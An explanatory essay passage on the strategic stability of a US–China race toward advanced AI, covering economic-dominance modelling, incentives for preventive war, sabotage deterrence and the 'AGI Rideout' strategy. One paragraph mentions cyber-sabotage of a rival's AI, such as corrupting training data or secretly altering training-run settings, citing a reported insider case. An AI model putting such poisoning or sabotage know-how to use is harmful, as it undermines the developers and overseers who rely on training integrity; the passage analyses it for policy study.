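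The upper limit of 0.5 is also partly a guess. Sytsma based it on estimates that automating AI research could make software progress about four times as fast, and assumed that a quarter of the extra progress would stay with the leader despite copying. If only a twentieth stayed, the limit would be about 0.1. He presents the results as a study of mechanisms, not a forecast. The model leaves out alliances and assumes that AI can replace human labour completely and that people can control it.

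If such a gap did open, the follower could not outbuild the leader. A leader 100 times as rich that spent a tenth of its income on AI hardware would spend as much on it each year as the follower's whole economy produced in ten years. But this advantage would come from production, and it would be slow to build. In Sytsma's shorter summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the hundredfold gap took a median of about ten years to open when AI progress sped up further AI progress and 14.5 years when it did not, though a few runs took only three. A nuclear-armed follower would have most of that time to strengthen its forces.

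The country with the best AI might not win. Almost all of the 82 runs that reached dominance without self-feeding AI progress did so by reinvesting in hardware, and according to the same summary, China has shown it can build infrastructure on a very large scale.

### Attacking before the gap opens

A rival that expects to lose the race has a reason to act early. Sytsma tested what would happen if the follower tried to hold the leader back once the leader was five times as rich. The stronger of his two packages combined tight limits on chips with limits on how fast the leader could build more hardware. Its toughest version prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of cases where AI progress did not feed on itself, but in only 12 percent of cases where it did. Acting earlier helped in both sets of cases.

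The same incentive can lead to war. In a 1995 article, Fearon explained why two states may fight even though both would be better off with a deal. Suppose they dispute something worth 100. If the rival fights now, it has a 50 percent chance of winning and would suffer losses worth 20, so fighting is worth 30 to it on average. If it waits until the leader has better weapons, it can expect a deal worth only about 10. Both states might prefer a permanent deal that gave the rival 40, but the leader can't easily prove that it would still honour the deal once it was strong enough to break it.

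In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), the RAND researcher Philip Root uses a simple game between the United States and China to show a similar trap in AI development. In the game, both economies grow most if the two countries cooperate, but if they play only once, each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. Real governments deal with each other repeatedly, so they have more reason for restraint. But a government that expects to be helpless after losing the race may treat it as a game it can play only once.

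Beliefs about a first-mover advantage can affect a government's response even if they are wrong. In a series of RAND exercises, participants advised the US government on how to respond to the arrival of artificial general intelligence. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that those who thought the technology would favour whoever got there first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

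Pimpale thinks a rival could combine several kinds of cyberattack to delay the leader by several months, which could cancel most of today's seven-month American lead. The rival could, for example, corrupt the data used to train an AI or secretly change the settings of the training run. In 2024, an intern at the Chinese company ByteDance reportedly disrupted colleagues' training runs for months, apparently on his own. An intelligence service could probably do more damage. But Pimpale also thinks sabotage has to come early, because wrecking an AI doesn't affect weapons it has already helped to build.

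Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace by deterring states from seeking AI dominance. Under their proposal, "mutual assured AI malfunction", any state that tried would expect its rivals to disable its AI projects by cyberattack or, if necessary, by bombing. Michael Mazarr of RAND, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that neither the United States nor China could destroy hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He also doubts that either would know when to attack, since AI improves in many small steps and intelligence about a rival's progress would be unreliable. Each side might watch the other so anxiously that a misunderstanding could start a war.

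Mazarr thinks a sudden disarming weapon is unlikely because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and improve some fields long before others. If he is right, a rival would have more time to respond and less reason to attack. He admits that what governments believe will matter as much as whether he is right.

### Reducing the pressure to strike first

Frelinger and Mueller propose an alternative to winning the race or slowing it down, which they call the AGI Rideout strategy. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter whatever new weapons an adversary's AI produces. They model the strategy on the changes that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, when both sides came to rely on forces that could survive an attack.

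Such a strategy could reduce the pressure. A rival would gain less from sabotage if it would do little lasting damage to American AI, and the United States would have less reason to panic when a rival pulled ahead if it could counter new weapons quickly. Mazarr makes similar proposals, including dispersing and protecting data centres, and adds that the United States and China should publicly promise not to attack each other's AI projects.

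However, protecting the leader's AI could frighten a rival that was counting on sabotage as its last means of catching up, and the rival might attack before the protection was complete. The strategy would work best if both countries could counter new weapons. During the Cold War, each side's submarines could reassure its own leaders without threatening the other side's submarines.

Pimpale also suggests a treaty under which the leader would hand over military technology, or even the weights of an AI, if it broke its promises, so that the rival could catch up. Pimpale expects the leader to demand large concessions in return, because the leader's bargaining position would improve with every year of delay. The rival might have to give up access to minerals, markets or a share of the resources in space in exchange for a promise about weapons that did not yet exist.
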